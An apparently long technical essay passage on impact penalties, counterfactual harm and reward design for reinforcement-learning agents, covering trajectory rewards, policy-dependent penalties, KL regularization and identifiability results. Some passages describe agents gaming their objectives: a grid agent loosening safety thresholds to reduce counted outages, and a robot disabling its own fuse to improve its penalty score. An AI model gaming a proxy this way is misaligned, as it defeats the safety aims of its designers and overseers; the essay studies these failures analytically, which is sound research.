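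The reward also depends on the designer's starting probabilities. If the original mechanisms have a probability of 90%, a death has a harm score of 0.05 after treatment 1 and 0.45 after treatment 2. The records are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the probability is still 90% after a million patients. Learning therefore can't correct a bad starting guess here, as it ordinarily would.

If both buildings are equally likely, entering either room blindly has an average penalty of 0.495. If the agent can first inspect the locks from the hall, it can enter the room that doesn't lock, with a penalty of 0.09, so the inspection is worth up to 0.405 times the weight of the penalty. A trajectory reward for the larger environment gives the agent this incentive to inspect, because the score can use whatever the inspection adds to the log. The agent can't lower its expected penalty by skipping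 the inspection, since the score for an uninspected room is the average of the scores that inspecting it might reveal.

### When the log breaks the tie

More detailed records can also remove the tie between the treatments. Suppose allergic reactions are visible and the hospital records them. A death with a reaction gets a harm score of 0.5, whichever drug the patient took, and a death without one gets 0. This single rule gives the correct expected harm under both the original and the swapped mechanisms.

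One trajectory reward works across a set of environments if every history that can occur in several of them has the same average penalty in each. The designer can then score each history by that average without knowing which environment produced it. Staying in room A fails this condition because its penalty is 0.09 in one building and 0.9 in the other. If a red light marked the door that locks, the histories would differ between the buildings, and one reward would work in every building where the light was reliable.

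The set can't include every environment, because a light may be wrong, and an allergic reaction may mean something different in another environment. In a third hospital, the drugs might work the same way, but only patients who would die untreated are allergic to treatment 2. The survival rates are still 0.8 with treatment and 0.5 without it, but every patient who dies after a reaction would have died anyway, so the correct harm score is 0 instead of 0.5. Even an ordinary change, such as which patients have an allergy, can mislead a fixed reward, although neither impossibility theorem shows how often to expect such changes.

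### Reward models learned from people

Many AI developers train a reward model instead of writing a reward by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the network's scores. If the network's score depends only on what happened, it is a trajectory reward, even if the people who trained the network were thinking about what would have happened otherwise.

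Richens and colleagues describe an assistant that manages a patient's medical care. In their feedback, clinicians penalize actions that are harmful compared with standard treatment. The assistant seems safe in training because its reward encodes the clinicians' judgements, but the theorem implies that some distributional shift would make it choose needlessly harmful treatments.

Suppose the clinicians know the original mechanisms of the two treatments and their feedback corresponds to λ = 2. The reward model learns a score of 1 for survival, −1 for a death after treatment 2 and 0 for any other death, and then the two treatments swap mechanisms.

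| | Value under the learned reward | Correct harm-penalized utility after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The feedback made the agent safer in training, but after the shift the agent always gives treatment 1, which now kills some patients who would have lived without it. An agent rewarded only for survival would be indifferent between the treatments. If it chose at random, it would do less harm, because it would give treatment 1 only half the time.

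Preferences about what an agent is able to do raise the same problem. Raters who know only the first building will penalize an agent for entering B, and the reward model may learn that B is bad rather than that locked rooms are bad. Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning algorithms fit an ordinary Markov reward to their data, so they use the wrong kind of model whenever people's preferences depend on what was possible.

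Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a related danger. Their agent knows its environment and maximizes a proxy reward r̂, which may come from code or human comparisons and which the designer fixed before the agent learned about that environment. In one example, a coding agent for an electricity grid earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

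They prove a lower bound on how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward r* to be safe:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(v ‖ ε)

Here v is the lowest acceptable performance, and ε is close to 0 when an agent that optimizes an arbitrary reward reliably does badly by the designer's standards. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is small, the designer needs to identify many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable.

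With v = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. It becomes impractically large only if p or ε is much smaller. Marklund and colleagues argue that such small values are realistic, since what they call an outcome may be a record of everything a coding agent observes. But the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the rest. They extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but still assume that the groups are independent of each other. Reward models are useful because people's judgements about one case often carry over to others.

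Their model also assumes that a correct fixed reward over outcomes exists, and they study how much information the designer needs to convey it. With the swapped treatments, no such reward exists. More comparisons from the original hospital might make the proxy a better guide to what the clinicians wanted there, but they would only make the agent more confident in wrongly avoiding a drug after the swap.

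Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward continually, using feedback on what the agent does and letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe. In the hospital, updating would help only if the clinicians learned something about the new mechanism, for instance by seeing which patients had an allergic reaction. If they saw only the treatment and whether the patient lived, they would have no reason to change their ratings.

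## What changes when the penalty depends on the agent's own policy?

If the penalty depends on the agent's own policy, a trajectory reward can fail even in a single, fully known environment. The construction for a known environment gives each history one score, its average penalty over the hidden noise. That works only if two agents with the same history and noise incur the same penalty. If the penalty also depends on what each agent might have done on other runs, one score can't be right for both.

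### The mixture test

If a fair coin toss at the start decides which of two policies an agent follows, the agent's expected trajectory reward is the average of the two policies' expected rewards. This holds for any two policies because expected reward is linear in the trajectory probabilities.

Suppose an agent puts a coin on a table and chooses which side faces up. With the agent off, somebody would toss the coin, so heads and tails would be equally likely. Let p be the probability that the agent shows heads. The penalty is the distance between the two distributions, which we measure as half the sum of the absolute differences:

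½ · (|p − ½| + |(1 − p) − ½|) = |p − ½|

| Policy | Penalty | What linearity requires, given the first two rows |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | 0.5 |

If a trajectory reward scores "always heads" and "always tails" equally, it must give the fair toss the same score, but this penalty makes the fair toss strictly best. So no trajectory reward can match this penalty, even though the environment contains no hidden noise and the designer knows everything about it.

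The failure comes from comparing distributions instead of outcomes. Suppose instead that someone tosses a second, fair coin on every run, and the agent loses a point if the two coins differ. The expected penalty is then ½ for every policy, so a constant trajectory reward matches it.

A designer who needs only the right ranking can use a weaker test. A penalty of p² gives the fair toss ¼ instead of the required ½, but it ranks policies just as p does, and p is the expected value of a function that scores 1 for heads. No trajectory reward can reproduce a ranking that places a mixture above both of its parts, below both, or level with only one. The delivery threshold ranks the mixture level with only one part, and the coin penalty ranks it above both.

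### Auxiliary values and defaults

Attainable utility preservation passes the test because its auxiliary values are calculated for the best possible behaviour under each auxiliary reward, so they do not depend on the agent's own policy. On-policy learning methods, however, estimate the reward the agent would get by continuing with its current policy. Using one of these methods to calculate the auxiliary values would make the penalty depend on that policy.

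For example, an agent can go into a workshop or wait in the hall, and in either case it then paints a box red or blue. The auxiliary reward is 1 for a red box. Let p be the probability that the agent paints the box red in the workshop, and q the probability that it would paint it red after waiting. The best achievable value is 1 in both places, so going to the workshop normally incurs no penalty. With on-policy values, the penalty is |p − q|. If q is ½, this is the same as the coin example.

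The agent also has an easier way to lower its penalty than tossing a coin. It can change what it would do in a situation that never arises. If it always goes to the workshop, it never has to act on q, so it can paint every box red and set q to 1, which brings the penalty down to 0. If it set q to 0 instead, the penalty would be 1, but the trajectory would be exactly the same.

A penalty that depends on the policy can still be written as a trajectory reward in some cases. For example, a penalty equal to p depends on the policy, but it is the expected value of a function that assigns 1 to a red box from the workshop.

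Auxiliary values that the agent is still learning depend more on its past behaviour than on its current policy. Turner and colleagues use a learning rate of 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one. Suppose all estimates start at 0 in the hall with two rooms. If the agent stays in the hall for one step and then enters B, its estimate is 1 for both actions, so the unscaled penalty for entering B is 0. Once it has stayed ten times, the estimate for staying is about 6.5 and the penalty is about 5.5, while the correct penalty is 9. The penalty is a fixed function of the whole training run, treated as one long trajectory, but as a reward for a single episode it keeps changing until the estimates settle.

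A baseline can also depend on the policy. A hospital might choose its own usual practice as the default for measuring harm. Suppose it gives treatment 2 to a share p of patients at random and leaves the rest untreated, and the default for each patient is another random draw from the same policy. Treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have lived untreated, and withholding it kills 40% who would have lived with it. The expected harm is therefore

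p(1 − p) · (0.1 + 0.4)

This is 0 if the hospital treats everyone, 0 if it treats nobody, and 0.125 if it treats half, so the mixture is worse than either policy alone. Using last year's practice as the baseline would solve this problem, because the baseline would no longer change with the policy.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes, as a safeguard, that a very powerful AI system maximize U = u − μR, where u is a bounded utility function for its task, R measures its impact and μ is the weight on R. A signal has to pass through an unstable gas to turn the system on, so there is a tiny chance that it stays off. R compares the probabilities of possible worlds given that the system is on (X) with their probabilities given that it is off (¬X).

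No two such worlds would match atom for atom. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by the values V of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. One of their measures is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all combinations of values.

Comparing probabilities keeps chaotic side effects from counting as impact. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. Breakfast decided the election, but nobody could have predicted that, so R stays small.

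In the coin example, this R gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so no trajectory reward can replace it. Taking a maximum also lets the system make a huge change with little penalty by acting randomly. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely without the system, and the system picks at random from a million others that would never have occurred. R is then one in a million, although the system has replaced every possible future. Half the sum of the absolute differences would be 1, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could work, and this example is a reason to prefer one.

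Another of their measures is the amount of data an observer would need to detect, with odds of more than 10 to 1, that the system had been on. (As printed, the measure is higher for systems that are harder to detect, so it would have to enter U with the opposite sign.) Suppose the system lays out a hundred coins. If it always shows heads, the observer needs to see four coins, because the odds double with each one. The same is true if it always shows tails. If it tosses one coin and makes all the others match, the observer needs to see five, so this measure fails the mixture test too.

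Armstrong and Levinstein reject the Kullback–Leibler divergence for comparing complete descriptions of the world. A complete description includes whether the system is on, which has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other, so the divergence is infinite. They suggest looking for a bounded measure but don't settle on one. A later review, *Low impact agency* (2023), still finds low impact hard to define.

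### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence when they fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Leaving out the prompt, a common objective is

E[r(y)] − β · Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here y is a response, r(y) is its score, π(y) is its probability under the model in training, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy. The sum over all responses is the divergence. It is finite as long as the reference policy gives some probability to every response the model in training might produce.

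In practice, a training program can subtract β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) from the score of each sampled response. This looks like a trajectory reward, but π(y) changes whenever the model does. Splitting the logarithm separates the part that changes from the part that doesn't:

E[r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] − β · Σ π(y) log π(y)

The expression in square brackets is a fixed function of the response, so its expected value is an ordinary expected trajectory reward. The remaining term is β times the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability across responses.

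Suppose the reference policy is a fair coin toss, heads scores 1, tails scores 0, and β is 1. The values below use natural logarithms.

| Probability of heads | Expected score | Divergence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The best policy shows heads 73% of the time. In general, it multiplies each probability in the reference policy by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

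A developer might try to turn this into a trajectory reward by training the model to the optimum and then freezing the penalty for each response. In the example, heads and tails would then both score 0.62, so the frozen reward would give every policy the same value and would no longer favor 73%.

### Trajectories, lotteries and policies

Subramani and colleagues compare their seventeen ways of stating an objective by asking which can express every policy ordering that another can, in every environment. Three of the seventeen correspond to the differences between these penalties:

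- A function of trajectories is a trajectory reward.
- A function of *trajectory lotteries* scores the whole probability distribution over histories that a policy produces.
- A function of policies can give any number to any policy, and can distinguish policies that differ only in states they never visit.

Functions of policies are strictly more expressive than functions of trajectory lotteries, which are strictly more expressive than functions of trajectories. The coin penalty must be a function of the lottery because p can't be determined from a single history, and the workshop penalty must be a function of the policy because q can't be determined even from the complete lottery.

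| Penalty | Enough to state it in a known environment |
|---|---|
| Best achievable auxiliary values | function of trajectories |
| Auxiliary values during learning | function of the whole training run |
| Auxiliary values under the agent's own policy | function of policies |
| Harm compared with the agent's own usual practice | function of trajectory lotteries |
| Distance between outcome distributions | function of trajectory lotteries |
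| Divergence from a reference policy | function of trajectory lotteries |

The divergence penalty also fits a narrower formalism, *regularised RL*, which subtracts αF[π(s)] from the reward at each step, where F can be any function of the action probabilities in the current state. Subramani and colleagues prove that no trajectory reward can match this objective when F is entropy and α is positive, because two deterministic choices can tie while any mixture of them is worse.

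The reference policy can vary from state to state even though F doesn't take the state as an input. The designer can use the same split of the logarithm, adding α log π_ref(a | s) to the ordinary reward and letting F be the negative of the entropy. This works if the reference policy gives every action a positive probability.

Some orderings of policies cannot be represented even by a function that assigns each policy a real number. Subramani and colleagues show that this can happen when the ordering is *lexicographic*, as when a designer wants to minimize expected harm first and use the task reward only to break ties.

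More expressive formalisms are usually harder to use. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those at the top of their diagram is tractable in general, but they don't measure the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability. One difficulty is estimation. A single run gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's expected trajectory reward. But after one run of the coin example, even a fair tosser seems always to show the same side, so its estimated penalty is 0.5. After 100 runs the estimate is still about 0.04 on average, although the true penalty is 0. If the agent never waits in the hall, no number of runs is enough to estimate the workshop penalty, and somebody would have to inspect the policy itself.

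Some functions of lotteries are easier than the general case. In *convex reinforcement learning*, the objective is a convex function of how often the agent makes each transition. Regularised RL is easier still, because its extra term is a sum over steps.

Some of the theoretical equivalences have limited practical use. Subramani and colleagues prove that a nonlinear function of an ordinary discounted return can express anything a function of trajectories can. Their proof uses rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so that the trajectory can be recovered from the return, but this requires unlimited numerical precision. A function of a lottery is also equivalent to a function of many expected returns, but this may take one reward for each possible transition, which is 1,600 rewards with 20 states and four actions.

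These results concern *stationary* policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. An agent with memory can toss a coin once and press the same button twice. On average, it makes each transition as often as an agent that tosses before each press, but their trajectory lotteries differ. Subramani and colleagues note that their impossibility results still hold for agents with memory, though some of their positive results do not.

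### When tossing a coin is best

With an expected trajectory reward, a mixture of two policies is never worth more than the better one, so an agent never needs to randomize. With the coin penalty, the agent does need to randomize, and its preferences violate independence. If showing heads earns a bonus of 0.1, "always heads" is worth −0.4 and "always tails" −0.5, so the agent prefers "always heads". Mixing each policy equally with "always heads" reverses the preference, because "always heads" mixed with itself is still worth −0.4, while "always tails" mixed with it becomes a fair toss, worth 0.05.

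Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such objectives are reasonable exceptions to the axiom or are unreasonable. They add that someone who accepts the axioms may gain little from anything more expressive than a trajectory reward.

Sometimes the designer really cares about a larger outcome. Suppose a company deploys a thousand copies of the agent and wants about half of the coins to show heads. It could treat the thousand coins as one trajectory and penalize the distance between the share of heads and one half. If every copy tosses its own coin, the average penalty is about 0.013. If all of them follow a single toss, it is 0.5, the same as for "always heads" and "always tails". This is a trajectory reward, and it passes the mixture test. It also distinguishes separate tosses from a shared one, which the original penalty does not, because each copy shows heads half the time either way.

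Distribution penalties also interfere with *dynamic programming*, the standard method of finding a policy by working backwards from the last step. It assumes that the best action in a state doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in states it can no longer reach. Suppose a light turns red or green with equal probability before the agent places its coin. Placing the coin heads up on green and tails up on red gives a penalty of 0, and so does the reverse. Whether heads is the right choice on green therefore depends on what the agent would have done on red, so the designer can't solve the two cases separately. A divergence penalty of the kind used in regularised RL has a separate term for each step, so a modified form of dynamic programming still works.

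The same dependence can lead an agent to abandon its plans. Suppose the agent sees a green light and recalculates its penalty, counting only what can still happen. Showing heads for certain now carries a penalty of 0.5, so the agent would rather toss a coin. If the toss comes up heads and it recalculates, it would rather toss again. This violates the intuition that if it is rational to choose a plan, it should be rational to carry it out, which Schwarz describes in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, a blog post on causal decision theory.

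Armstrong and Levinstein make the stronger claim that an agent will try to change its goal if that goal is not a utility function, and they point out that R is not one. The coin example doesn't support this in general, because an agent that calculates the penalty once, over everything that could have happened from the start, has no reason to toss the coin again.

They also worry that the system calculates R from its own probability estimates, which it might modify. An agent committed to low impact should want its future versions to share that commitment, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring.

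### Would the agent restrict itself?

Impact penalties that don't depend on the policy have drawn a similar criticism. Another blog post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, argues that penalizing an agent for what it *could* do gives it a reason to restrict its own future options.

Suppose a robot starts seven steps from a red button, and pressing the button is not part of its task. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for pressing the button. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's ability to earn this reward is 0.9^d when it is d steps from the button. Its eight-step path to its goal comes within three steps of the button and ends seven steps from it, so this ability rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and then falls back to 0.48.

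Suppose the robot can first take a fuse out of its arm. Putting the fuse back takes seven steps, and the robot could do this while walking. It would then need seven steps to press the button from anywhere on the path, so its ability to press the button stays at 0.48. The table shows the undiscounted sum of the penalties in an environment where only the robot moves.

| Baseline | Total penalty with the fuse in | Total penalty with the fuse out |
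|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 0.50 | 0 |
| Starting state or inaction | 0.94 | 0 |

The robot would give up some task reward to remove the fuse, even though it would never have pressed the button. If giving up reward to limit one's later choices counts as time-inconsistency, all three baselines produce it.

The usual reply is that attainable utility preservation is a Markov reward in a fixed environment, and an agent that maximizes such a reward with discounting has no reason to depart from its own best plan. This is correct if the environment includes removing the fuse as an action and the state records whether the fuse is in. The robot then plans to remove the fuse and walk past the button, and at every later step it still prefers to continue. The same is true of the inaction baseline if the state includes a clock.

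The reply doesn't apply if the robot removes the fuse by some means that the model leaves out. The penalties before and after the removal then come from two different environments, and a result about one fixed environment can't connect them. A comment on the blog post questions whether an action outside the environment's set of actions makes sense. The post concedes that describing the restriction as part of the state makes the agent formally consistent, but argues that the two descriptions are nearly equivalent. The post is right on the practical point, because the robot removes the fuse under either description, and a designer who wanted a low-impact robot now has one that disables itself to improve its score.

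An agent that resets its baseline whenever it replans can also be inconsistent in Schwarz's sense. Suppose a robot with a starting-state baseline plans to push a box aside, fetch a coin and push the box back. After fetching the coin, it replans with the current state as its baseline. Putting the box back would now count as an impact, so the robot leaves it where it is.

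## Can the penalty be estimated from recorded trajectories?

A designer who knows the environment can turn a penalty with a fixed baseline into a trajectory reward. Most designers know much less and would have to estimate the penalty from records of what agents or doctors did and what happened next.

Whether the penalty can be estimated from recorded trajectories depends on which actions the records leave out. If the agent visits room B a thousand times but never tries the door, the records can't be used to learn how the lock behaves. A single try would be enough if the lock always behaves the same way. If it catches at random, a hundred tries would give its failure rate to within about ten percentage points. Anyone who can take every action in every state often enough can learn the transition function τ, and then calculate attainable utility preservation, relative reachability or any other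 penalty that depends only on τ.

Harm to a patient is harder to estimate because it depends on the joint distribution of the patient's *potential outcomes*, the outcomes under each available treatment. A doctor sees only one of these outcomes for each patient, so even a perfect trial can't determine that distribution.

### How much harm the survival rates allow

Both treatments in the running example raise the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected harm, q, is the share of patients who would live only if untreated. Given q, the two survival rates determine the shares who would live either way, live only if treated, or die either way.

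| | Lives if treated | Dies if treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives if untreated | 0.5 − q | q | 0.5 |
| Dies if untreated | 0.3 + q | 0.2 − q | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

No share can be negative, which gives the earlier range of 0 to 0.2 for q. For any survival rates s₁ with treatment and s₀ without it, the same reasoning gives

max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ q ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁)

The bounds are sometimes tight enough to choose an action. The harm-penalized utility is 0.8 − λq with treatment and 0.5 without, so if λ is below 1.5, treating is better for every q within the bounds. But the bounds don't help score individual records, because a death after treatment should get a harm score of q/0.2, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

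Recording more about each patient can help. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two groups of equal size.

| Blood test | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Negative | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| All patients | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Overall survival rates are the same as before, but we now know the treatment kills at least 10% of patients who would otherwise have lived. Treating only those who test positive would raise overall survival to 0.9.

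A trial can also be combined with records of doctors' choices. Suppose the doctor who recognizes robust patients, but doesn't record which ones they are, gives treatment 2 only to them. Her records show that 80% of treated patients survived and that no untreated patient did. With s₀ = 0, the formula gives a harm of 0, although every patient who died on the treatment would have lived without it. A trial shows that half of all patients would survive untreated. Since none of her untreated patients did, that half must be the half she treated. A fifth of them died, so the harm is exactly 0.1, whereas the trial alone gives only a range. Few doctors' judgments are accurate enough to narrow the range this far.

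### When the missing information doesn't matter

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out which objectives avoid the problem altogether. They write the objective for a single decision as a loss ℓ(d; y, x), where d is the decision, y lists all the potential outcomes and x is what the decision-maker knows about the case. A policy's *counterfactual risk* is its expected loss. A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value under any two joint distributions of potential outcomes that would produce the same observable data.

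Their theorem assumes *strong ignorability*. This means that, given x, the recorded decisions were independent of the potential outcomes, and that every decision had some chance of being made. A randomized trial meets both conditions, while the doctor with the hidden knowledge violates the condition of independence. Under strong ignorability, the difference in risk is identifiable for every pair of policies if and only if the loss is *additive*:

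ℓ(d; y, x) = ϖ(y, x) + Σ ωₖ(d, yₖ, x)

where the sum runs over all available decisions k. Each weight ωₖ depends on the decision made and on just one potential outcome. The intercept ϖ can combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it can't depend on the decision.

An additive loss is enough because the expected value of each weight depends on the distribution of one potential outcome, which we can learn from a trial, and the intercept cancels when we compare two policies.

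The treatment example shows why nothing else will do. Raising q by one percentage point moves 1% of patients into each of the groups "lives only if treated" and "lives only if untreated", and takes 1% out of each of the other two groups. Neither survival rate changes, so an identifiable comparison of policies can't change either. Let Δ be the loss from treating a patient minus the loss from not treating the same patient. Then we need

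Δ(dies either way) + Δ(lives either way) = Δ(lives only if treated) + Δ(lives only if untreated)

Koch and Imai derive this equation as a complete test for two decisions and two outcomes. We can apply it to the harm-penalized utility if we reverse the sign to make it a loss.

| Patient | Loss if treated | Loss if untreated | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives either way | −1 | −1 | 0 |
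| Lives only if treated | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lives only if untreated | λ | −1 | 1 + λ |

The left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is λ, so the loss fails the test for every positive λ. It fails because it counts a death caused by treatment more heavily than a death caused by withholding treatment. Koch and Imai find that any loss with this kind of "do no harm" asymmetry fails.

Some losses that refer to counterfactuals do meet the condition. Regret, for example, is the best outcome the patient could have had minus the actual one. The best possible outcome doesn't depend on the doctor's decision, so it goes in the intercept, and regret ranks policies the same way as ordinary utility.

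For larger problems, Koch and Imai turn the test into a system of linear equations that a computer can check without any data. The system grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and two outcomes and 20 decisions give about 21 million loss values.

### Two options and three

When there are only two options, every additive loss has an equivalent that depends only on what happened:

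ℓ′(d; y_d, x) = ω_d(d, y_d, x) − ω_d(1 − d, y_d, x)

Suppose a hospital wants to avoid unnecessary treatment, so it adds 0.5 to the loss whenever it treats a patient who would have lived without treatment. This formula lets the hospital instead subtract 0.5 whenever an untreated patient lives.

| | Original loss | Converted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | −0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.55 | −0.8 |
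| Treat nobody | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.75 |

Treating everyone is better by 0.05 under both losses. Koch and Imai prove that the two losses rank all policies in the same order under every joint distribution. A score computed from the actual record can therefore replace this counterfactual penalty without changing the ranking.

A third option breaks the equivalence. In an example from the same paper, a judge can release an arrestee, release the arrestee under supervision, or order detention until trial. The judge wants to prevent new crimes, and detention always does. A crime costs 1, supervision 0.03 and detention 0.3. The judge also regrets needless harshness. Detention costs an extra r for each milder option that would have prevented a crime, and supervision costs an extra r/10 if the arrestee would have committed no crime when released. In the paper's numerical illustration, 40%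 of arrestees would commit no crime if released and 45% would commit none under supervision. The expected losses are

- 0.60 for release
- 0.58 + 0.04r for supervision
- 0.30 + 0.85r for detention.

Each regret term involves one potential outcome, so the loss is additive and a trial can identify the ranking. Detention is best if r is below about 0.35, release is best if r is above 0.5, and supervision is best in between.

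Suppose r is fixed at 0.4 and arrestees in another city behave the same way under supervision and detention, but commit more crimes when released.

| Share who would commit no crime if released | Loss from supervision | Loss from detention |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.596 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.584 | 0.52 |

The judge should supervise in the first city and detain in the second. A loss that depends only on realized outcomes gives supervision and detention each the same value in both cities, so it can't rank them differently from one city to the other. With two options, the only unrealized outcome is the one the other option would have produced, so the designer can move the penalty to that option, where the outcome is realized. With three options, the choice between supervision and detention can depend on what would have happened on release.

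So some objectives cannot be written as one fixed reward for every environment but can still be estimated in each one. The judge's regret and the penalty for locked rooms are both examples, while counterfactual harm can be neither written as such a reward nor estimated in each environment. Koch and Imai describe the additional terms as measuring the difficulty of a decision. These terms make the loss lower when few of the other options would have worked, whereas an ordinary loss depends only on how well the chosen option worked.

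The judge might also want an extra penalty for releasing people who commit a crime but would not have done so under supervision. This penalty depends on two potential outcomes at once, so the loss is no longer additive. Given the crime rates, this group could be anywhere from 5% to 45% of arrestees.

One general solution is to assume *monotonicity*, which means that no patient or arrestee would do worse under a higher-ranked option than under a lower-ranked one. Koch and Imai prove that, under this assumption, every counterfactual loss is additive when outcomes have only two values. If supervision never causes a crime, the group above is exactly 5%. For the two treatments, monotonicity means that treatment never kills anyone who would have lived, so q is 0. The assumption makes harm identifiable by assuming there is none. A trial can refute monotonicity, as the blood test did, but can't confirm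 it.

These results may seem to conflict with the earlier derivation, in which any counterfactual penalty became an ordinary reward once the causal model was fixed. For a single decision, that derivation gives the loss

ℓ_P(d, y_d, x) = E[ℓ(d; Y, x) | Y(d) = y_d, x]

where P is the joint distribution of the potential outcomes Y. There is no conflict, because this loss changes with P, while Koch and Imai ask for one ordinary loss that works under every P. To use the formula for harm, a designer needs to know q. For the judge's regret, knowing the separate crime rates is enough. The designer can take them from a trial, pretend that the potential outcomes are independent, and still get an ordinary loss that ranks policies correctly in that city, because every joint distribution with those rates gives the same ranking. Another city would need another trial.

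### Assuming a correlation

Instead of restricting the objective, a designer can assume the missing joint distribution. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach to decisions over many steps. Its reward for action a at step t is

Rₜ(a) = Yₜ(a) − β · HR(Xₜ; a, a′)

where Yₜ(a) is the outcome, Xₜ is the state, a′ is a reference action, and HR is the harm rate, here the share of people in that state who would do worse under a than under a′. The harm rate depends only on the state and action, so this is a Markov reward once the rate is known. It compares outcomes at the same step, which means that a drug that helps this month and injures next month incurs no penalty.

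To estimate the harm rate, the researchers use a *copula*, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. They have to choose the correlation ρ between a person's two potential outcomes in advance. For normally distributed outcomes,

HR = Φ((r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / σ), with σ² = σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′

Here r is the mean outcome, σₐ and σₐ′ are the standard deviations under the two actions, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose an action improves the mean outcome by 1 and both variances are 1.

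| Assumed correlation | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 31% |
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% |

All four rows fit the same data equally well. The choice of copula also matters, because without assuming one, the two outcome distributions would allow any harm rate from 0 to about 62%. The paper acknowledges that data can't identify ρ and recommends trying a range of values.

Learning then takes two stages. The program first estimates the mean and variance of the outcome for each state and action, calculates the harm rates, and subtracts β times the harm rate from each recorded outcome. It then applies *fitted Q-iteration*, which needs only recorded data. Starting from an arbitrary estimate of the Q-values, it computes for each record the target

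R̂ + γ · max Q(x′, b)

where R̂ is the adjusted outcome, x′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions b. It fits a new function Q to these targets by least squares and repeats the process with the next batch of records. The learned policy picks the action with the highest Q-value.

The paper proves that this policy falls short of the best one by at most the sum of three terms: one for errors in the harm rates, one for errors in fitting Q, and one for the arbitrary starting point. More records and iterations shrink the last two terms, but they shrink the first only if the assumed correlation ρ is right. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the designer assumes 0, the harm rate in the example above stays wrong by 23 percentage points however many records are added.

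Each of the 100 simulations followed 1,000 people over 20 steps. In the table for the linear environment, harm is the average size of people's losses relative to the reference action.

| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Random actions | 1.548 | 0.134 |

A light penalty removes 44% of the harm and lowers the outcome by less than 2%. The paper's main text gives β = 0.5 for this result, but its sensitivity table gives β = 0.1. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't reduce harm further and makes the outcome worse than acting at random. In a nonlinear environment, a β of 0.9 reduces harm from 0.096 to 0.035 and the outcome from 3.780 to 3.380.

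These simulations hardly test the counterfactual part of the method. In them, ρ is 1 and the noise has the same variance under both actions, so σ is zero. As a result, in each state either everyone is harmed or no one is, and the average outcomes already show which.

The researchers also used a published dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly measurements over 60 months. They grouped the drug combinations into four actions and took one as the reference. Without a penalty, the learned policy had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268, compared with 3.35 and 0.383 for the treatment policy in the data. The table shows the results with the penalty, outcome first and harm rate second.

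| Weight on harm | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 5.32, 0.122 | 5.32, 0.126 | 5.70, 0.130 |
| β = 5 | 5.11, 0.081 | 5.09, 0.109 | 5.25, 0.113 |
| β = 7 | 5.10, 0.065 | 4.90, 0.065 | 5.07, 0.077 |

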